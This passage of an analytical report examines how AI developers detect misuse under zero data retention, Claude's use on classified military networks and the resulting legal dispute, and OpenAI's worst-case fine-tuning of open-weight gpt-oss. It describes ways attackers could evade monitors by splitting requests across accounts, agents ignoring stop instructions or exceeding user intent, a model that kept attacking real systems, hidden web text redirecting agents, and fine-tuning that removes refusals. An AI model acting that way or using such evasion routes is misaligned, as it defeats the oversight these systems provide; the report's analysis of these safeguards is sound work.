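Many of the companies that objected accepted that retention helps catch attackers. They objected because they have duties to people who never agreed to share anything with Anthropic. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, a bank's may contain information that could move share prices, and a drug company's may contain reports of patients' side effects. Anthropic acknowledged that tight rules govern who may see such material, and that these companies' own staff are already trained and cleared to review it. If Anthropic also held the data, a company might have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts before using the model.

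The risks and benefits of retention also fall on different people. If retained prompts help Anthropic stop an attack on a hospital, the hospital benefits, but if someone steals a law firm's retained prompts, the harm falls on the firm's clients, who had nothing to do with the attack. Very few customers are attackers, so almost everything the developer keeps comes from innocent use.

That theft is a realistic worry. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published an unusually direct test of it in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Dragos planted "canary tokens" in about two million prompts. These are bait, such as working passwords to empty accounts, that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Dragos put a different set in each prompt, so it could tell exactly which prompt someone had read.

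From July to November, the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, it found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Real customers' requests were passing through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

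Dragos sells security services, but other companies took its findings seriously. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three of them and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each the access point for one model at one host. Some of these withdrawals were only precautionary, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The research found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

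The study supports the customers' fear of breaches but is weaker evidence that ZDR would protect them. In two of the three breaches, some stolen requests had been marked for zero retention, according to a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). An intruder already inside can copy a prompt while the model is answering it. ZDR still limits the damage if the host actually deletes the data. An intruder with two days of access can then take only two days of prompts, instead of the 32 days' worth available if the host keeps a 30-day log.

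Customers can't easily check that a host deletes anything. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that one AI lab's systems extracted the planted links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention. Requests sometimes passed through several resellers, and the privacy setting bound only the first. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, admitted that its security monitoring had saved links from requests marked for zero retention and automatically visited some of them. It has since turned this off on the routes it confirmed and deleted the saved links.

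Even a clean result would not have shown that hosts stored no prompts, because a canary only detects the use of a prompt. A host that stored every prompt but never used one would have passed. Most of what Dragos found also concerned hosts and resellers, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would guard a 30-day log.

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. OpenAI had to keep saving new data until late September. The order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A similar order could have extended Anthropic's 30-day limit, since both companies allow themselves to keep data longer when the law requires it.

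Finally, many customers didn't trust the developers. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission, and OpenAI says it doesn't do so by default. But both collect metadata from business customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that it is hard to find out exactly what that metadata includes. A customer might worry that a developer could study how the customer's staff work and build a competing product without training on any prompts. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used retained data this way, though customers would have had no good way to find out if it had.

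### The reaction, and Anthropic's partial retreat

An adviser to businesses told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the June rule. In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies against relying on the leading AI developers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that customers "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the knowledge they have to reveal. Both men stood to gain from the warning, because their companies sell AI services. By September, Nvidia, Palantir and others were restricting which models their employees could use, or what they could use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of reporting by The Information.

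OpenAI saw an opportunity and, on 19 August, publicly repeated that business customers could have full ZDR. It also previewed a way to check their traffic for misuse while keeping ZDR. This put Anthropic in an awkward position, because if one developer keeps data and its rival doesn't, cautious customers and attackers both have a reason to switch. The developer that keeps data then loses sales, and some of the misuse it wanted to catch moves to its rival.

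The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required records in their own cloud accounts (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September. Its software would check the records for misuse, and any warnings would go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

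Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away after pushback. That is a fair description of the interim offer. Anthropic had argued in June that it couldn't safely offer these models without keeping data, but it was now willing to go without that data for some of its largest customers. The offer covered Fable but not Mythos, possibly because Fable's extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse made the risk easier to accept.

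The original rule had applied to those customers for 12 weeks, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three of those weeks because of the US government's order. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement how many stolen credentials it had found or how many attacks the retained data had helped it catch. Those figures would have been the most useful evidence in the dispute, and without them it is hard to say how much safety the company gave up.

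Storing the logs with the customer addresses the objections about who may read them and who holds the keys. It doesn't restore zero retention, because a copy still has to exist, as Popular AI stressed. An intruder in the customer's cloud account could steal that copy, and someone suing the customer could ask a court for it.

By late November, business customers could keep the prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). But in the autumn version of its policy, Anthropic still applied the 30-day rule to any organisation with ZDR that had not received notice that it was eligible for the new terms.

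## Two systems for detecting misuse in data the developer cannot read

Logs kept by the customer help against misuse only if somebody searches them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced software that searches the logs without showing the text to the developer's staff. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

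The two systems differ mainly in where the alerts go. OpenAI receives a label for each alert and can act on it. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

Both systems are for business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's 30-day rule from June still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

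### Where the text and the alerts go

A customer that combines ZDR with PSP must set up storage that it controls. OpenAI's software analyzes related requests together. If it finds a pattern of misuse, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only the category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's staff cannot read the text even after a flag, though they can view images that may show child sexual abuse.

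With EFS, prompts and responses go to the customer's own cloud account, and the customer encrypts them with its own keys. When Anthropic's software detects something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from storage or feed into its existing security alert system. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in its own records.

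| | OpenAI: PSP with ZDR | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's infrastructure | Customer's cloud account |
| Who controls access and keys | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some services |
| How far back it looks | No period announced | A "rolling window"; up to 30 days on Amazon Bedrock |
| What the developer learns from an alert | Category and severity | What the customer reports |
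| Who reads the text behind an alert | Customer | Customer |
| Who can act on the alert | OpenAI and the customer | Mainly the customer |

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped Anthropic design EFS, said of the split, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment.

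Anthropic did not say in its announcement how long the rolling window is. The Stack reported that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, which could be a problem if a customer deletes its records while the software still needs them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible Bedrock customers keep ZDR until the end of 2026, after which AWS will retain all their traffic for up to 30 days and check it automatically. AWS will not share the text with the models' developers.

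Under Private Retention, which used to be called "Eyes Off", OpenAI itself stores the encrypted text. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own servers for which only the customer would hold the keys. But its API documentation doesn't mention customer-held keys for Private Retention, and refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more detail. If a court demanded the text and OpenAI's staff had no way to unlock it, they couldn't comply without the customer's help or a change to the software.

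Private Retention has practical limits too. Customers can't use it for image generation or live voice. OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests", but it doesn't give the sample's size. Suppose it is 10%, and an attacker sends 20 requests that look only slightly suspicious. If none of them sets off a classifier, the software will have about two to analyze, which is probably too few to reveal a pattern.

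### What Anthropic itself learns

Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer and its own employees don't need to review them. According to Abdullahi, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic's September announcement did not mention these reports, so it gave no deadline for them and no penalty for leaving something out.

Anthropic also keeps classifier results under ZDR, but the classifiers check requests one at a time. If the misuse is visible only when 20 harmless-looking requests are read together, Anthropic may not find out unless the customer reports it. The company hasn't said whether it receives even a count of the Safety Cases that its software creates.

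This is a big change from June, when Anthropic wanted its own approved reviewers to be able to open flagged conversations. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in the Chinese-language CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI was content to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it would leave both the alert and the case with the customer.

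Anthropic says this is because many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own people to do the reviewing. Its design partners included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. According to Help Net Security, eight members of a financial security group spent months working with the company on who would hold the data and when a human could look at it. Anthropic still thinks human review is useful, because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms.

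Customers can also decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company without a security team, for example, might prefer to let Anthropic's staff look at its flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and have to find people to handle the alerts.

### How software could read text that staff cannot

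In practice, software has to decrypt a prompt before it can judge whether the prompt is harmful. A developer that says its staff can't read the text therefore has to explain what stops them from using that software to read it.

One answer is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the people who run the machine can't look inside. An enclave is only useful to a customer who can tell what is running in it. The customer can find out through remote attestation, which Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes as a way for others to verify an enclave's identity and integrity. A developer could use the two together like this:

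1. The developer lets outside experts inspect its analysis program and calculates the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
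4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to the enclave. The program reads the text inside and sends out only an alert.

Neither company says in its announcement that its system works this way, but both have studied the technology. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for confidential computing (the general name for such methods) and remote attestation in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for running models inside enclaves.

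Attestation shows which program is running, but somebody still has to check that the program is safe. A badly written program could include part of a prompt in an alert. A fixed format for alerts would help. For example, if OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, it could receive only 100 different labels, and a single label can't contain the text of a prompt. A label could still reveal something the customer wants to keep private, such as an intrusion at a bank.

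Updates are harder to deal with because every change to the program changes its fingerprint, so an expert has to approve the new version before customers release their keys to it. But developers want to update their detectors quickly when attackers change methods, and they don't want attackers to read the code. A developer could show the code only to auditors, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

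Outside audits can find flaws in a system's privacy protections. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a review of Meta's system by the security company Trail of Bits. The company found a weakness that could have let a malicious server identify the user behind a request, even though Meta had designed the system to hide users' identities.

Without attestation, customers can check less. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains how customers can replace the key that protects data stored with Anthropic, or withdraw the company's access to it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* states that every operation Anthropic performs with the key appears in the customer's cloud logs. Heavy use of the key on a day when no employees were working would give the customer good reason to ask why, but the logs would not show what the software did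 with the text after decrypting it. Gogia thinks the general approach is entirely feasible and the hard part is verifying it.

People who aren't customers can check almost nothing. Neither company appears to have published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of alerts so far. The detection rate could be measured without exposing any customer's data. Banks already hire security testers to imitate attackers, and some could have their testers misuse a model for several days to see whether an alert arrives. If 18 out of 20 such exercises led to an alert, the true detection rate for the methods tested would probably be between about 70% and 99%, which is a wide range but much better than no figure.

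### A stolen key

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank engineer. He spends five days using the bank's account to map another company's network, test stolen passwords and sort the data he finds. He sends only a few requests a day, and each looks like one the bank's own security testers might send.

Suppose that with PSP, OpenAI's software connects the requests by Saturday. The bank gets a full alert and OpenAI gets a label, perhaps "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI can suspend access that evening, even if nobody at the bank is working. On Monday the bank's staff read their own records, cancel the stolen key and ask OpenAI to restore access.

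OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it would enforce its rules on a ZDR customer. For customers without ZDR, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. If it did that to the bank, everyone there might lose access because of one stolen key. OpenAI's API lets the bank attach a separate identifier to each user's requests, which would make it easier to suspend a single user. But the thief is using the engineer's key, so the engineer would probably lose access too.

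With EFS, the software would put a Safety Case in the bank's storage on Saturday. A security team that works through the weekend could cancel the key within minutes. The team could also check facts that Anthropic doesn't have, such as whether the engineer is on holiday. If nobody opens the case until Monday, the thief could keep using the key for two more days. Anthropic's ordinary classifiers could still block one of his requests, though he has been getting past them since Thursday.

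EFS therefore suits a large bank better than a small software company. The bank probably has someone watching security alerts all night who may respond faster than OpenAI would, while the small company's alerts might go to a programmer who checks them once a week. Any customer should keep the records where a thief can't reach them from the stolen account. Otherwise the thief could delete the evidence, or read the Safety Case and learn that he has been noticed.

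### When the customer is the attacker

Now suppose the customer is a small consultancy that passed Anthropic's checks and is using its account for extortion. With EFS, the Safety Case goes to the extortionists. They learn that the software has detected them, and they have no reason to tell Anthropic. Anthropic would have to rely on flags from single requests, tips from victims or other companies, and its original decision to approve the customer.

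That decision does provide some protection. Anthropic confirms each organisation's eligibility, and its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying doesn't guarantee access. An extortion gang would have trouble passing as a major bank. But Anthropic is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, which puts another company between it and the user. And even a real bank could have a dishonest employee on the team that receives the alerts.

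OpenAI's design is better for this case because OpenAI receives the label even if the consultancy doesn't cooperate, and can close the account. But the label may be a false alarm, so OpenAI still has to decide how much to trust it. OpenAI could read later flagged messages by moving the consultancy to Safety Retention, but by then the full alert would have warned the consultancy to be careful.

The consultancy could then appeal. OpenAI lets customers explain legitimate activity and share whatever text they choose. An honest security tester could send the conversations and a contract showing permission to test the target. The extortionists could also claim to be testing and, because they hold the records, leave out or edit the worst messages. OpenAI could detect edits by keeping a fingerprint of each message, but its announcement doesn't mention this.

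Appeals are also awkward for innocent customers. To show that a flag was wrong, a law firm might have to send OpenAI a client's privileged documents, which is what it bought ZDR to avoid. OpenAI did not say in August who would decide appeals or how long they would take. Tetali's talk lists appeals among the difficulties of such systems, along with trust boundaries (which people and machines each side has to trust).

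### An attack spread over several customers

Both companies want to find attackers who spread their work over several accounts. This is much easier when the accounts belong to the same customer, because each customer's text is in separate storage under separate keys. Neither company has described a way for its software to compare text across customers.

An attacker with keys stolen from four banks could split 20 suspicious requests among the banks. The software would then detect too few at any one bank to raise an alert, and OpenAI would receive no labels to compare.

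The developer can still compare metadata. If the requests at all four banks came from the same network address, the developer could connect them without reading any text, but a careful attacker would use different addresses. If the attack was large enough to trigger an alert at each bank, OpenAI would at least see four similar labels in a short time. Anthropic would see the same pattern only if the banks reported their cases.

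Anthropic relied on searching its own records when it investigated the espionage group GTG-1002 in 2025. With EFS, that investigation would have been much harder, because investigators would have had to know which customers were affected and then ask each one for its records.

### From an alert to a repair

PSP and EFS are also meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. EFS looks for agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. The developer has to fix these problems, because the fault may be in its model, but a label gives it very little help in doing so.

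Suppose OpenAI receives a label meaning "agent ignored a stop instruction, high severity". The agent may already have started the command when the instruction arrived. The software that shortens long conversations may have removed the instruction, or hidden text on a web page may have told the agent to continue. Or the model may have read the instruction and disobeyed it. OpenAI would retrain the model for only some of these causes, but the label would be the same for all of them.

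Anthropic's researchers needed full transcripts to work out why Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems during a security test. They couldn't have rerun the incident from a Safety Case that contained no prompts or responses.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the text in EFS to train its models or its classifiers. Customers asked for strict privacy, so this is a sensible promise, but it means Anthropic can't use the text of a false alarm to improve the classifier unless the customer separately agrees to share it.

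Voluntary sharing could also mislead the developer. Suppose customers receive 100 alerts, of which 80 are false alarms and 20 are real incidents. They send in transcripts of 30 false alarms because they want fewer interruptions, but of only two real incidents because the rest are embarrassing. False alarms then make up 94% of the alerts the developer sees, compared with 80% of all alerts. The developer might make its detector less sensitive as a result, and miss more of the incidents that customers were least willing to discuss.

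A customer can describe what happened without sharing anything confidential, and the developer can then build a similar task with invented data. This could work well for a fault that occurs regularly, but it would work badly for an intermittent one, like the compiler fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

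## Claude on classified military networks

When US military and intelligence agencies ran Claude on classified networks, Anthropic couldn't read their prompts, and much of what they did with the answers was secret. A bank that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, by contrast, can choose to tell Anthropic what an alert was about. Anthropic had forbidden the agencies two uses by contract, and in early 2026 those limits led to a public dispute with the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself.

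### Through Palantir to a government cloud

In November 2024, Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Palantir's environment was accredited for Impact Level 6, which Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* describes as a level for data critical to national security. This accreditation allowed Claude to handle material up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

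From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit, gives the best public description of what Anthropic could see there. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the department or its main contractor. The department and the cloud companies tested the model and decided whether to use it. After that, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model, which went through the same tests.

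Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. By contrast, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under a commercial zero-retention contract.

The remaining source of information was feedback from the customer. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency to fix it. Customers have good reason to report a fault that interferes with their work, but less reason to report that they broke a usage limit. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance, which is encouraging evidence of the model's quality but little evidence of how they used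 it.

### The executive's question

The US military reportedly used Claude in its operation in Venezuela in January 2026. Appeal judges were less specific in an April order, writing that the Department of War had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024 (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

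The district court's order also describes an exchange about one operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though the existing contract clearly allowed it. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplied the department with operational support software. The order doesn't name the operation, the executive or the supplier, so it isn't certain that the exchange concerned Venezuela.

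The two sides disagree about what the comment meant. Michael treated it as a sign of hostility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and he said publicly on 26 February that it had never objected to particular military operations. Both accounts could be partly true, since a question from the company that wrote the usage rules can sound like an objection without being one. The district court found nothing in the record showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

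The order also doesn't explain how the executive knew about the operation. Anthropic had no logs to consult, so it could have learned of Claude's role only from someone else, such as a supplier, an official or a journalist. Asking a supplier was one of the few ways it could find out more. The department then counted the question against it, which may make other developers more reluctant to ask.

### Two limits that Anthropic could not check

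By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had asked in autumn 2025 for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

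Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI made possible things lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic could not have detected a breach of either limit from its own records. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a separate court filing in which the company wrote that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch". The court mentions no breach in its order, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because Anthropic had no way to look for one.

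Reading the prompts would have been of limited help, because they may leave out the context needed to judge a request. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match 5,000 phone numbers to names and addresses. The prompt may not show whether the people are American, whether a court approved the collection, or whether colleagues have sent a thousand similar lists. A model used with weapons might give the same answer whether an officer reviews it or another program acts on it immediately. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed it was using the tools and said that humans made the final decisions. An outsider would need to know how the whole system worked to check that humans did.

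To verify that its two limits were being followed, Anthropic would have needed to know a good deal about the department's operations. This is close to the supervision the department refused to accept.

A limit may have some effect even if the developer can't check whether it is followed. The department's lawyers might advise officials to respect it, contractors might worry about breaking their agreements, and an employee who saw a breach could cite a written rule. All of this depends on people inside the department or its contractors, so Anthropic would still be trusting its customer.

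### What the government objected to

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Michael gave the most concrete example, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

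If they proposed that, the objection is strong. An officer may not have time for a phone call, and Anthropic could hardly judge the request without learning about the operation. A private company would also be deciding whether to allow a lawful use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The district court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

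The department also feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. It dropped this argument during the lawsuit, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models. The same lack of access kept Anthropic from checking whether its limits were being followed.

The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Each side was now worried about something it couldn't fully inspect, Anthropic about how the department used the model and the department about how the model would behave. The department could at least test each version before using it, and the district court noted that the department had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Tests can miss problems, especially when a model detects that it is being tested. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than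 any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference was the department's distrust of Anthropic.

Judges disagreed about how much that distrust should count. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government didn't trust might be reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

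### What OpenAI said it would be able to see

Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the department's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* noted that OpenAI's deal was not yet a formal contract.

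OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits were "more enforceable" than those in Anthropic's original contract. The table compares OpenAI's description with what the court record shows about Claude Gov.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | In the cloud only, not on equipment in the field |
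| Safety checks during use | A monitor scores prompts but can't block them | OpenAI runs its own safety systems and decides how they work |
| What reaches the developer | Feedback and requests from the department | Potentially, whatever the safety systems and cleared staff can report |
| The developer's staff | Respond to feedback | Cleared OpenAI employees are "in the loop" |

Running a model only in the cloud lets the developer's classifiers check requests as they pass through a server. Classifiers are much harder to maintain on a device that may have no connection. OpenAI also said it would not provide models with their "guardrails off", so the model itself might refuse some forbidden requests. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that the company would send engineers to help keep the models safe.

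If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could notice some misuse that Anthropic would have missed, such as an explicit request to track many Americans. Its classifiers would still have trouble with the phone numbers in the earlier example, because the prompt doesn't contain the facts that matter.

Cleared employees might know some of those facts. How much they could learn would depend on whether they could read prompts and ask about the wider operation, or only helped the department set up the software. Anthropic couldn't read prompts even though it had held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. An employee who saw a breach on a classified network would also be limited in what they could tell uncleared colleagues, let alone the public.

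Amodei was much harsher. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published and the district court quoted, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won business his company was losing, which is a reason to give his opinion somewhat less weight. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the opposite view, and outsiders can't test either view without knowing, for example, how often the safety systems had blocked a request on the classified network and what happened next.

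The department accepted, at least in outline, terms under which OpenAI runs safety systems and keeps its own staff involved, so it apparently did not object to every form of oversight. It may have seen a difference between a supplier that checks the model's use under agreed rules and one that expects a phone call before it makes an exception.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

The department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 27 August, the district court in California found one designation unlawful, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The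 majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

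The department did not wait for the outcome, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report summarised by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It had meant to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence. By then the department was working more closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

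## gpt-oss and other open-weight models: what comes back after a download

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI put the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, online for anyone to download. OpenAI doesn't know who most of the people running them are. Anthropic at least knew who the customer was and had a contract when Claude ran on the US military's classified networks.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB, which many home computers have. The licence lets people change the models and pass them on.

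OpenAI can't undo the release of gpt-oss. It could delete its own files but not other people's copies, and the larger model is small enough to keep on a portable drive. When GPT-4o began flattering users, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone in about a day. If gpt-oss had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but everyone running the model would have to hear about it and choose to install it. Someone who found the fault useful could keep the old version indefinitely.

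### Testing for the worst case

Because OpenAI would receive no logs after release, it had to estimate beforehand how harmful the model could become. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further) to remove its safeguards, so testing it as released would not have been enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this fine-tuning themselves. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

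The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version was trained with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. The hacking version was trained on 264 exercises that involved breaking into a system to retrieve a flag.

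The researchers compared both versions with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

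The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. No model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. An attacker who made that many attempts on a live system would risk being noticed, but someone searching downloaded software for flaws could try as often as they liked.

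OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned these other models, so gpt-oss probably had less of an advantage than the scores suggest. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added only a small risk.

But a comparison with existing models becomes more permissive with every release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, every step looks small, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering the absolute risk too.

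### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. For example, OpenAI reran a protocol test after fixing an earlier version that had overstated the models' performance.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also had no mandate to consider better-funded organisations, such as a biology start-up that might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result. An attacker could then download abilities they could not have afforded to create.

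METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not disclose what scores would count as "High". The company said it had set thresholds in advance but did not explain its reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft but says its conclusions did not change.

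The forecast is also hard to check. OpenAI could compare its forecasts for ChatGPT models with real traffic after release, but it has no such traffic for most uses of gpt-oss.

### Six indirect signals

A developer of an open-weight model does still learn some things after release.

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
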